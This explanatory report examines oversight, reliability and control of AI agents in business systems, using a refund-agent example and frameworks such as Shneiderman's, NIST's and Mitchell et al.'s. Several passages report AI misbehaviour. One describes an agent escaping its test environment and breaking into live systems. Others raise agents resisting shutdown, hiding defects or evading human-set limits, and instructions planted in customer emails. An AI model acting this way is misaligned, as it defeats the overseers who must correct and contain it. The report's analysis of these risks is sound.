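# Oversight and Reliability Requirements for Autonomous AI Agents in Business Systems

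## What is an autonomous agent in a business system, and what counts as oversight?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. Companies now run such agents inside their enterprise systems, such as accounting, customer or order systems, which hold their records and run their processes. An agent can change a delivery address, close a complaint or send money in these systems, often with nobody checking each step. Whether it deserves trust depends partly on the agent itself and partly on what the people around it can see and can still stop or undo.

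The idea of an autonomous agent is older than language models. Researchers in business process management, the discipline of designing and running a company's routine work, were already trying out goal-seeking software agents in the 1990s (Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues, 2025). Definitions still differ. *Agentic Business Process Management*, the 2025 paper that describes this history, uses a textbook definition that requires a program to persist over time, adapt to change and pursue goals. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses a broader definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions.

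An agent works in a loop. A large language model (LLM) receives a goal as text, along with a list of the tools it may use and the inputs each tool expects. It then writes a tool call, which requests a single action in another program, such as reading a record or sending a payment. The model only produces text, so ordinary software runs the call and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next call. AI Hero's *building effective agents* quotes Anthropic's description of agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The loop ends when the model signals that the job is done or when it reaches a limit the developer set, such as a maximum number of rounds.

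In a fixed script, by contrast, a programmer has written every step and branch beforehand. Robotic process automation, which many companies adopted in the late 2010s, works this way, following rules to carry out simple, repetitive tasks. One of the 22 practitioners whom Vu and colleagues interviewed expected agents to do far more than "dumb botting, where I always have to tell it everything exactly", though none of the 22 had practical experience with the new kind of agent. A refund script needs the customer to tick a box marked "damaged", whereas an agent can handle a message like "the thing turned up in bits". But with an agent, the company no longer knows the steps in advance, and the same email may lead to different steps on different days.

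A chatbot that only answers questions can read the same email and also get the refund policy wrong, but somebody has to act on its answer before any money moves. When an agent gets the policy wrong, the payment may already have gone out.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop sets up an agent to handle refunds. The agent has tools to search the order system, open the refund policy, send a refund through the payment service and email the customer. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The order contained a £40 kettle and a £30 toaster, so the correct refund is £40.

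1. The email arrives and starts the agent. The model reads it and settles on what the customer wants. It can go wrong here already, by taking a request for a replacement as a request for money, or by accepting a claim that only a photograph could support. The email is also text from a stranger, and a fraudster can write instructions to the model into it.
2. The model calls the order search. This customer has two recent orders, and the search returns both. If the model picks the wrong one, every later step will run smoothly on the wrong record.
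3. The model opens the policy, which allows refunds for damaged goods within 30 days of delivery. The file may be last year's version. Or the model may count the days from the date of the order.
4. The model calls the payment tool with an order number and an amount. Here it can choose the right tool and still give it the wrong input: £70, the order total, where it should have put £40.
5. The payment service replies, or fails to. If the connection drops just after the money has left, the model sees only an error message and may send the refund again.
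6. The model emails the customer and closes the case. If the payment in fact failed, the email announces money that never left the shop.

The first three steps only read information, so a mistake there costs nothing until step 4 turns it into a payment. Step 4 is therefore the natural place for a check, but checking there is awkward because most of these mistakes look like ordinary business by then. The payment service will accept a £70 refund on a £70 order because it is a valid transaction, and a customer who receives £30 too much may not report it.

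### Where people can step in

Human oversight is people's ability to monitor, understand, stop, override or reverse what an automated system does. Its several forms differ mainly in when the person intervenes.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. An approval gate is the point where the agent must wait for that approval. In the shop, the gate would come between the model's request for a payment and the payment itself.

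With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A supervisor might have a screen of refunds in progress and a button that halts them. This form of oversight depends on the supervisor having enough time to step in. If the agent pays a refund twenty seconds after receiving the email, the supervisor has twenty seconds to stop it, and less if several hundred other cases are on the same screen. A shop can give the supervisor an hour by holding every payout for that long.

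Oversight after the fact means that people check finished work, usually a sample of it, and correct what they can. It is good at finding patterns. If the agent makes 1,000 refunds a day and 10 are wrong, an auditor who checks 20 at random each day, and recognises every error on sight, has about an 18% chance of finding a wrong refund on any one day and about a 64% chance over five days. An audit will therefore probably find a steady fault within a week or two, but it will almost certainly miss any particular bad refund. Because the audit happens after the money has been paid, the shop can fix the agent but may not get the £30 back.

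*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, sets the boundary of oversight at the power to override a decision. Under its classification, people still have a role in an automated lending decision if they can overturn it afterwards, but are out of the loop if they cannot. By that test, reading a log of payments that nobody can reverse is weak oversight, though it may still improve later payments.

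As people gain experience with agents, they seem to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent's work. Anthropic measured this in Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions; by 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters and does not require approving every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the figures are consistent with it. They come mostly from programmers watching their own work on their own screens, however, and may not apply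 to a supervisor monitoring refunds for a few hundred strangers.

### Four designs for the same agent

The shop can connect this agent to its systems in at least four ways. These adapt the categories that *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) uses to sort public templates on the automation platform n8n. Following one error, the £70 refund that should have been £40, through each of the four helps to compare them.

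In the most cautious design, the agent only drafts. It reads the email, looks up the order and proposes an amount and a reply, but it has no payment tool. A clerk opens the payment system and types in the refund. The error gets through only if the clerk copies the agent's figure without looking at the order.

Next, the agent can prepare the payment and wait at an approval gate while a person decides. Whether the clerk catches a mistake then depends largely on what the request shows. "£70, damaged item, within 30 days" looks fine on its own. If the request also lists the order's two items, a £40 kettle and a £30 toaster, the clerk can easily see that £70 covers both items and not just the damaged one. The shop also has to decide whether an unanswered request lapses, waits, or goes to a manager.

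A fixed rule can take the clerk's place. Ordinary code checks that the order exists, that it was delivered within the last 30 days, that it has not already been refunded, and that the amount is under £100 and no more than the order total. If every check passes, the payment goes out; otherwise, the request goes to a clerk. This rule stops the double payment from step 5 and would stop a misplaced decimal point that turned £70 into £700, but it lets the £70 through. The shop could also check the amount against the price of the damaged item, but the code would have to rely on the model's reading of the email to identify that item. If the model misread the email, the code would check the wrong item's price.

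In the fourth design the agent pays directly. As soon as the model writes the tool call, the software runs it, and £70 leaves the account.

The rule-based and direct designs have no person in the loop for an ordinary refund, but either can still have oversight. A supervisor can watch the agent live, an auditor can sample its refunds on Fridays, or the shop can do neither. People tend to use "autonomous" both for an agent that pays without asking and for one that nobody could stop or correct, which are different things.

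### Autonomy, authority and capability

An agent's autonomy is how much it decides without a person. Its authority is what its credentials (the passwords and access keys it uses to get into other programs) let it do. Its capability is what it does well. A company can change any one of these without changing the others much, and it matters which one a given safeguard affects.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue for treating autonomy as a design decision. They define it as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their levels are named for the user's role, which is operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, in order of increasing autonomy. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while even a mediocre agent can run alone on a simple,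 well-defined task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has very little agency but high autonomy, because it can run all day unsupervised. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's framework for human-centred AI similarly separates how much a system automates from how much control people keep.

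Authority is close to Feng and colleagues' agency, but emphasizes what the agent is permitted to do. The refund agent might hold a key that can only refund existing orders, up to £100 each. Or it might hold the finance manager's login, because that was quicker to set up. The agent would behave the same way on most days, but if something went wrong, the key would limit the loss on any one refund to £100, while the login would hardly limit it at all. Instructing the model to "never refund more than £100" doesn't change the agent's authority, because it only makes a larger refund less likely, while a limit in the payment system makes it impossible. Similarly, if only an instruction makes the agent wait for the clerk's approval, it has the authority to pay without it. One practitioner in Vu and colleagues' paper set a limit on authority, saying that an agent should not change source systems or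 install new apps by itself.

The separation is imperfect. Moving an agent from drafting to approval, for instance, raises its authority as well as its autonomy, because it gains access to the payment system. More capable agents also get longer jobs, where approving every step becomes impractical. In Anthropic's data on customers' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Measurement blurs the separation further, since most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026).

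The best-known figures on how long agents work come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and publishes a "time horizon" for each model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software, times skilled people on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. In November 2026 METR updated the measure with much longer tasks, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

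That is a fact about capability, and METR says that the horizon does not measure how long an agent can act autonomously. A clerk might need five minutes for a refund, which is far inside a horizon of a week, but the shop needs to know whether the agent gets five-minute jobs wrong one time in fifty or one time in five thousand, which a 50% horizon was not designed to measure. The tasks behind the original measure also have answers that a computer can check, and models do less well on work that calls for judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. A computer can check much of a refund, but deciding whether the customer's story about the kettle is true takes judgement.

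Anthropic's figures from late 2025 and early 2026 are more relevant to autonomy in actual use, though agents have improved considerably since. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, growing smoothly rather than jumping with each new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were not yet giving the models all the independence they could handle. METR's estimate of nearly five hours for a Claude model of that period seems to support this interpretation. However, part of the gap arises because METR counts the hours a person would need, and agents usually finish several times faster.

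Anthropic also looked at nearly a million individual tool calls by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. A Claude model classified the calls, without access to any later review in customers' own systems. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually undo a mistake. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of emailing a customer, which the refund agent does at the end of every case, just after it pays the refund.

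## How do human-centred AI frameworks define reliability, safety and control?

On the best-known scale of automation, people lose control as machines gain independence. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described its ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The levels run from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. In the short version that later writers usually cite, the computer at level 4 suggests one action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

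Most versions of the refund agent fit on this ladder. An agent that only drafts is at level 4, and one that waits for approval is at level 5. If the shop holds each payout for an hour so that a supervisor can cancel it, the agent is at level 6. If the agent pays directly and reports afterwards, it is at level 7. But the design in which ordinary code checks each refund and passes anything over £100 to a clerk has no obvious level, because the ladder only describes how a person and a computer share a single decision, and here a rule written by people governs thousands of refunds. The ladder also doesn't cover recovering money after it has been paid.

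Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. That year, he and two colleagues refined them by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Under this scheme, the drafting agent is highly automated in the first three stages and not at all in the fourth. A single scale remained popular, however, and the car industry uses one with six levels, from 0 (the driver does everything) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere).

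### Shneiderman's two axes

Human-centred AI design aims to increase what people can do while leaving them in charge. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that the ladder of automation levels forces designers into an unnecessary trade-off between human control and automation. He calls the ladder "mind-limiting" and admits that his own textbook repeated it. He instead puts human control and computer automation on separate axes, each running from low to high, which gives four quadrants.

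Clocks, mousetraps and land mines have little automation and little human control. Riding a bicycle, playing the piano and baking combine high human control with low automation, which people like because they enjoy doing these things themselves. Airbags, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes combine high automation with low human control because nobody could react in time. Shneiderman accepts this, but asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. For complex and poorly understood tasks, he wants high levels of both automation and human control. One of his examples is a phone camera, which sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaky hands. The user frames the picture, picks the moment and can touch the screen to move the focus from a bush to the person behind it.

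Shneiderman also uses hospital pain-relief pumps to illustrate all four quadrants. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. Sensors could vary the dose by time of day and body signs, which adds automation but gives the patient no more control, and no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels. A trigger that the patient squeezes adds control, but it needs a lock that blocks another dose for six to ten minutes and limits the total over a few hours. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger and the overdose protection, uses machine learning to choose the dose, and explains the limits to the patient. A hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps, handles failures and reviews the audit trails.

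Shneiderman marks two danger zones at the far ends of the axes. His main case of excessive automation is MCAS, a flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX that depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and the pilots had no training in overriding it. Two crashes killed 346 people (Shneiderman, *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, 2022).

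Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a machine could have prevented. An interlock prevents such mistakes by blocking dangerous actions. Pilots can engage reverse thrust only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground, and some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test. The software equivalent is a range check. A clerk in the shop who can enter £700 instead of £70 by mistake has too much control, and a £100 limit in the payment system prevents this error by either the clerk or the agent.

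### Good practice or good behaviour?

Shneiderman wants systems to be "Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy", and he defines each quality by its source. A system is reliable "because of sound technical practices", safe "because of open management strategies that build cultures of safety", and trustworthy "because of well-designed independent oversight structures".

Technical practices include audit trails for reviewing failures and near misses, benchmark tests, and continuous review of data quality and bias. A safety culture needs committed leaders, staff who feel free to report problems, internal boards that review failures, and public reports of what went wrong. Independent oversight can come from regulators, professional bodies, certifiers, accounting firms that conduct audits, and insurers that pay for failures. The framework uses the word "trustworthy" rather than "trusted" because people sometimes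 trust systems that do not deserve it.

These definitions describe practices and institutions, not how often the system gets something wrong. To count as reliable, the shop would record which order the agent chose, which version of the policy it read and what it paid, and would test the agent on a standard set of old cases before each change. To count as safe, it would have a board review every near miss, such as a £700 payment that the limit blocked. To count as trustworthy, it would allow an outside audit. The shop could do all of this while the agent overpaid one customer in fifty, but it would at least know about the overpayments, which is the purpose of the practices. A shop that kept no records could not show that its agent was accurate, even if the agent made no mistakes all year.

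The definitions depend on the claim that good practice produces good behaviour. Shneiderman's best support for this is civil aviation, where flight recorders have been very effective. The comparison with AI agents is useful but inexact. A log shows which steps the refund agent took, but the agent may not repeat them when given the same email, so it can be harder to establish why a refund went wrong and whether a fix has worked.

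The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines reliability and safety by what a system does. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's guidance for organisations that build or use AI, contains these definitions and lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The first is validity and reliability, which NIST treats as the base for the rest. The other six are safety; security and resilience against attacks and shocks; accountability and transparency; results that people can understand; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

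NIST uses an international standard's definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Under defined conditions, a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment.

The reliability definition leaves several terms for the shop to specify. "As required" might mean refunding the right amount to the right customer, once. The interval might be a month, and the conditions might include the week after Christmas and emails written in poor English. The shop can then test whether its agent meets the definition, and experiments on agents can measure reliability in this sense. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. It also separates reliability from robustness, which is the ability to maintain performance across varied circumstances, including unanticipated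 uses. A refund agent could handle honest emails reliably and still follow instructions that a fraudster puts in an email.

Human oversight is not one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST includes it as a remedy when a system cannot detect or correct its own errors, and as a way to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended function. An agent could therefore meet the definition of reliability without human oversight, but it would not yet be trustworthy, because NIST also requires accountability, and a person or company has to answer for the result.

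NIST is revising its entire *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to the notice on the framework, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. These removals do not concern the definitions of reliability and safety.

### Meaningful control

Neither Shneiderman nor NIST gives a test for whether a person really controls a system. Philosophers and lawyers have tried to write one, at first for weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and says it still has no universally accepted definition.

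Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) develop a philosophical account of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first note that a person can be in the loop but control very little, for instance if their whole task is to press a button when a light comes on. They then propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, which they call tracking and tracing.

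Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. A system meets this requirement if it would have behaved differently had those reasons or facts been different. One image classifier, for example, seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies very well but was relying on the snow in the background, so it would classify a husky in the snow as a wolf.

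A refund agent can fail in the same way. Suppose it always refunds the order total, regardless of which item arrived damaged. If nine orders in ten contain a single item, it will get nine amounts in ten right, and a quick check may look fine. But when the £40 kettle arrives damaged in an order that also includes a £30 toaster, the agent will refund £70 instead of £40. The shop can test for this by giving the agent pairs of cases that differ only in the fact that ought to matter.

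Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet two conditions. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without anyone meaning harm. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets both conditions. In the shop's case, an engineer at the agent's supplier might know that the agent confuses order totals with item prices but assume that the shop checks for this. The shop's operations manager might accept the blame for bad refunds without knowing about the confusion.

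One acknowledged limit of the account is that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. If the shop set its agent to refuse valid claims from customers who seemed unlikely to argue, the agent would still be tracking the shop's reasons. The tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons ought to count, which is a separate moral question.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start with the person who does the overseeing. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they hold that someone is effective at it if and only if four conditions are met:

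- causal power: the person can change what the system does, or what follows from it
- epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation and about what each intervention would do
- self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through
- fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk

The first three together make the person morally responsible, on their account, and the fourth makes the responsible person useful.

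A clerk at the approval gate can fall short on any of these conditions. If the money has already left and the "decline" button only changes a label on the case, declining is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. If the request shows "£70, damaged item" but not the list of items, the clerk lacks epistemic access, as the 737 MAX pilots did. The clerk can also lack self-control if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. And a clerk whose bonus depends on clearing the queue may notice the toaster and approve the £70 anyway.

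Making clerks answer for their decisions may keep them attentive, but clerks who have to file a report after every override may stop overriding the AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, treats this partly as a matter of job quality and suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

The four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. They also say that some of their proposed links between working conditions and good oversight still need considerable empirical research. Their list is most useful for diagnosis, because it distinguishes between kinds of failure that a manager might otherwise put down to "human error".

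### Can control stay high at 5,000 refunds a day?

Suppose the shop grows until its agent makes 5,000 refund decisions a day. If a clerk needs one minute to check each decision, checking them all takes about 83 hours, more than ten clerks can work in an eight-hour day. A single supervisor would have less than six seconds per refund. The shop could hire enough clerks, but it would then pay for both the agent and much of the labour the agent was supposed to save. More likely, it will check fewer refunds, so control over each one will fall as automation rises, as on the 1978 ladder.

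*The Control Room for Agentic AI*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, argues that as agents take over executing work, the bottleneck becomes people's capacity to understand enough of what is happening to steer it.

Attention is a further problem that hiring may not solve. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, is especially likely when a system works well, because it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere. If the agent is right 99 times in 100, a clerk who approves everything unread is also right 99 times in 100. Shneiderman lists the difficulty of staying vigilant when people have less and less to do among the questions his framework leaves open. Automation, one of the framework's two axes, can therefore weaken human control, the other axis.

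How much this weakens the claim depends on how strongly one reads it. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, describes the two axes as independent. If that means only that designers can build something in every quadrant, the camera and the pain pump are good evidence. If it means that adding automation does not change the level of human control, Shneiderman's history of the car counts against it. He places the cars of 1980 at modest automation and high control, the self-driving cars of 2020 at high automation and inadequate control, and a car with high levels of both as a goal for 2040.

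The matter is hard to settle by measurement because the axes have no units. Shneiderman calls for future research to develop objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, people place the same product differently. The review gives a word processor with a spell-checker as an example of low control, while Shneiderman says designers have carefully arranged spell-checking to preserve control. He also lists anti-lock brakes both among the devices that allow no time for human control and among the successes that combine control with automation.

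The brakes make sense in both places because the driver's control depends on what is being controlled and for how long. The driver can't control the individual brake pulses, which last fractions of a second, but has more control over the few seconds it takes to stop the car than without the system. Shneiderman's 2022 essay develops this idea as "time frames of control", and it is the best reply to the objection about scale. In an aircraft, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond and pilots fly minute by minute. Ground controllers and airline managers change speeds and flight plans by the hour, and managers decide on maintenance by the week.

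The shop can divide its control in the same way. The agent picks the order and the amount within seconds. A supervisor watches totals through the day and can pause all payouts. An auditor checks a sample each week, and a manager decides each month what the agent may do. Sterz and colleagues count such measures as oversight because their definition includes reversing faulty decisions and adjusting a system's settings, as well as intervening while it runs.

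In a similar debate about weapons, some critics held that a person must make a decision close to the time of each attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures before launching the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, because a person can control an outcome without being near it in space or time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand the weapon well enough to know when its limits will hold.

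The same doubt applies to the shop. A manager who doesn't know about the confusion between order totals and item prices will think a £100 limit is safe, but it will let the £70 refund through. Setting limits shifts the need for understanding from the clerks to whoever sets them. A manager who does know about the problem can easily fix it by giving the agent only single-item orders and sending the rest to clerks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also recommend this kind of control. They suggest giving self-driving cars a separate lane if they cannot deal safely with cyclists.

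Limits set in advance can cap how much the shop loses in a day. If the only limit is £100 per refund, 5,000 refunds could cost up to £500,000 in a day, so the shop also needs a limit on the daily total. Neither limit is good at catching small, steady errors. If one refund in a hundred is £30 too high, the shop loses £1,500 a day without coming near either limit. Customers who receive too little will write again, much as a patient with too little pain relief squeezes the trigger again, so the shop's auditors should look hardest at overpayments.

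Reversing actions works best before the money moves. If emails arrive evenly round the clock, holding each payout for an hour means that about 200 payouts can still be cancelled at any moment. A supervisor who notices the agent refunding order totals can stop the agent and cancel the faulty payouts among those 200, but last week's payments are already in customers' bank accounts. Shneiderman observes that after a flash crash, when trading programs have lost billions in minutes, market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs. However, those managers also have authority over the trades, which the shop does not have over its customers' accounts.

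At 5,000 refunds a day, the shop can keep a high degree of control over the process but not the same control over each refund, so the reply answers only part of the objection. Having less control over individual refunds may be acceptable when the errors are £30 overpayments. But when the agent refuses a valid claim, what matters to the customer is that decision, and a well-run process does little to help them unless it includes a way to reach a person.

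Liu and Xu propose dividing work between AI and people by risk. AI would decide alone on low-risk routine tasks, such as basic customer support. Moderate risks would require human supervision, and people would make high-risk decisions. A refund is customer support but also moves money, so the category does not determine its risk level. The amount and whether the agent is granting or refusing the refund would be better guides.

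### Tool or teammate?

Shneiderman rejects the assumption, found in much of the writing on human-centred AI, that people and machines can share control as partners: "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He thinks designers who model computers on human colleagues neglect what computers do better than people, such as running sophisticated algorithms and showing a lot of information at once. He also wants it to be clear that people are responsible for the results.

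In a March 2026 message to his mailing list, *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, he extended the objection to the word "agent". He says the word has raised computers to the level of humans and caused many misconceptions. He argues that only people have goals and intentions, and that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". He wants fewer conversations and more control panels, with buttons, sliders and tick boxes that show people their options. For the refund clerk, that might be a screen listing the kettle and the toaster, each with its price and a box to tick, instead of a friendly paragraph recommending £70.

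In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) accepts that critics of the team metaphor have valid concerns about losing human control. But he describes AI's role as "tool + collaborator" because AI systems, unlike earlier tools, can now start actions themselves and adapt to the person they work with. He requires that people keep the leading role and the final authority.

Shneiderman and Xu differ less than their vocabulary suggests, since both would let a person overrule the refund agent. They disagree about what that person should expect from the agent. Shneiderman's language makes it harder for a manager to excuse a bad refund by saying "the agent decided". Xu's language fits how the agent works, since it starts when an email arrives and chooses its own steps. A clerk who thinks of the agent as a calculator may not watch for it picking the wrong order.

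The information scientist Chirag Shah, whose exchange with Shneiderman about search tools appears in the same message, agrees with much of this. He and a co-author had already argued that talk of "human-AI collaboration" obscures questions of accountability. But he thinks calling AI "just a tool" may understate the practical stakes. He writes that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what their users believe they know, because companies deploy them as if they had agency. Shah doubts that another framework paper is the most useful next step. For search tools, he would prefer a competition to build an interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than an empty prompt box.

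## Does an agent stop being trustworthy when no human oversees it?

People who say that an unsupervised agent cannot be trustworthy may mean that it will perform badly, that nobody can answer for what it does, or that no outsider is checking the company that runs it. The shop's refund agent could have one of these problems but not another at the same error rate.

### Performance, answerability and outside checks

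If trustworthiness means good performance, human reviewers matter only for the errors they catch. Suppose an agent gets 50 of its 5,000 daily refunds wrong and the clerks who approve them catch 30, so 20 bad refunds go out. Without the clerks, all 50 would go out. But if the shop also switches to an agent that gets only 10 wrong, fewer bad refunds go out than when the clerks were checking.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines trustworthiness as a record of keeping a specific promise, as judged by whoever receives what was promised. If a supplier's record worsens, the customer can watch the supplier more closely or find another one. Under this definition, oversight is a response to doubts about trustworthiness rather than a part of it.

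The arithmetic doesn't include the clerks' role in measuring the agent, though. The shop knows its error rate largely because clerks look at refunds. Without them, it loses both the 30 errors they catch and its running measurement of the agent, which could get worse without anybody noticing. Checking a sample of finished refunds would restore much of that measurement.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) addresses the separate issue of answerability, starting from the way institutions trust human operators. A clerk who considers sending refunds to a friend knows they could lose the job. An agent has no job or reputation to lose. Engineers can retrain it or cut its access after a bad refund, but the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry" and argues that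 a system isn't trustworthy just because it usually gives acceptable answers in tests.

One reply is that nobody expects an autopilot to answer for itself, and the law can hold its maker or user responsible. DeBardeleben accepts much of this but points out that liability mostly arrives after the harm. To stop a bad payment before it goes out, the company must meet its responsibility by setting limits and checks before the agent acts. That answer weakens the demand for a person behind every act, because a payment limit can block some bad payments with nobody watching. DeBardeleben also does not want to build agents that fear punishment, since an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects.

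Human approval doesn't guarantee an answer either. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) observes that someone can approve an agent's output without understanding any of it. Lumbroso cites felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion in racially patterned ways even when risk scores were identical. The rules didn't require judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and the pattern became visible only in a later statistical study.

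Lumbroso's remedy is to record, with every consequential choice, what would have changed it. The refund record might read "£40, because only the kettle was damaged; £70 if the toaster was damaged too". An auditor could then change the customer's email to say that the toaster was also damaged, and see whether the agent pays £70. This lets somebody check the agent's reason, but it does not provide a person who deserves the blame.

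The remaining meaning of oversight is outside checks on the organisation, which Shneiderman makes the source of trustworthiness. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes conditions for trusting autonomous systems, set out by the computer scientist Michael Winikoff, that are similar in spirit. There should be a social framework for recourse, the system should be able to explain a decision that harms a user, and testing should give assurance about its key behaviour. None of these requires a person to watch each refund. A shop could also have a clerk approve every payment and still fail on outside checks if it ignored complaints and showed its records to nobody.

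### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that people should not build fully autonomous agents. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model determines. At the lowest level, a program prints the model's text. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths, then picks tools and their inputs, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, it writes and runs new code, and this is the only level where they list the system as the sole party in control. The refund agent is one level below the top because its developers decided which tools exist.

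Their next premise is that risk rises as people cede control. They gathered statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, identified 14 values in them and judged how autonomy affects each. For privacy, safety and security, they found that more autonomy means more risk. Errors in early steps carry into later ones, and actions that are safe individually can combine to cause harm. An agent that uses the same screens as a person can delete files or spend money on a stored card without triggering a warning. For other values, such as efficiency, they found that autonomy brings both risks and benefits.

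This is a reasoned judgement, since the paper doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Autonomy is also hard to separate from authority in such a comparison. An unsupervised refund agent with a key limited to £100 per order may put less money at risk than a supervised agent with the finance manager's login. The premise is most convincing when only the supervision is removed and the agent's authority and competence stay the same.

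The argument about the top level is that an agent with complete freedom to write and run code could use it to get around the limits that people set. Later events give this premise some support. DeBardeleben describes a July 2026 test in which an OpenAI agent, working on hacking exercises, escaped its test environment through an unknown flaw and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues worked. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a person directing each step. DeBardeleben nevertheless traces the episode to human choices. OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed.

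Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy in two ways, and their conclusion rules out much more under one than the other. They first define it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels omits that condition. Under the table's definition, a programming agent that runs its own code inside a sealed test environment is already fully autonomous, so the conclusion rules out a product that many companies find useful. Under the longer definition, the agent must be able to exceed its limits, an ability few businesses would want.

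Finally, Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" from full autonomy that could justify the risk. They consider the views that such systems would help explain human intelligence, offset human errors or, if more general, help solve problems such as climate change. They answer that people should keep some control even over those systems. A business might object that the benefit is the labour saved, which at 5,000 refunds a day is the work of more than ten clerks. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that a stop button also counts as control and costs far less than ten clerks.

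Their closing example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The case supports keeping people in decisions about nuclear war, but it applies less easily to refunds, because a clerk with six seconds and a summary written by the agent lacks the independent information those people had and the time to use it.

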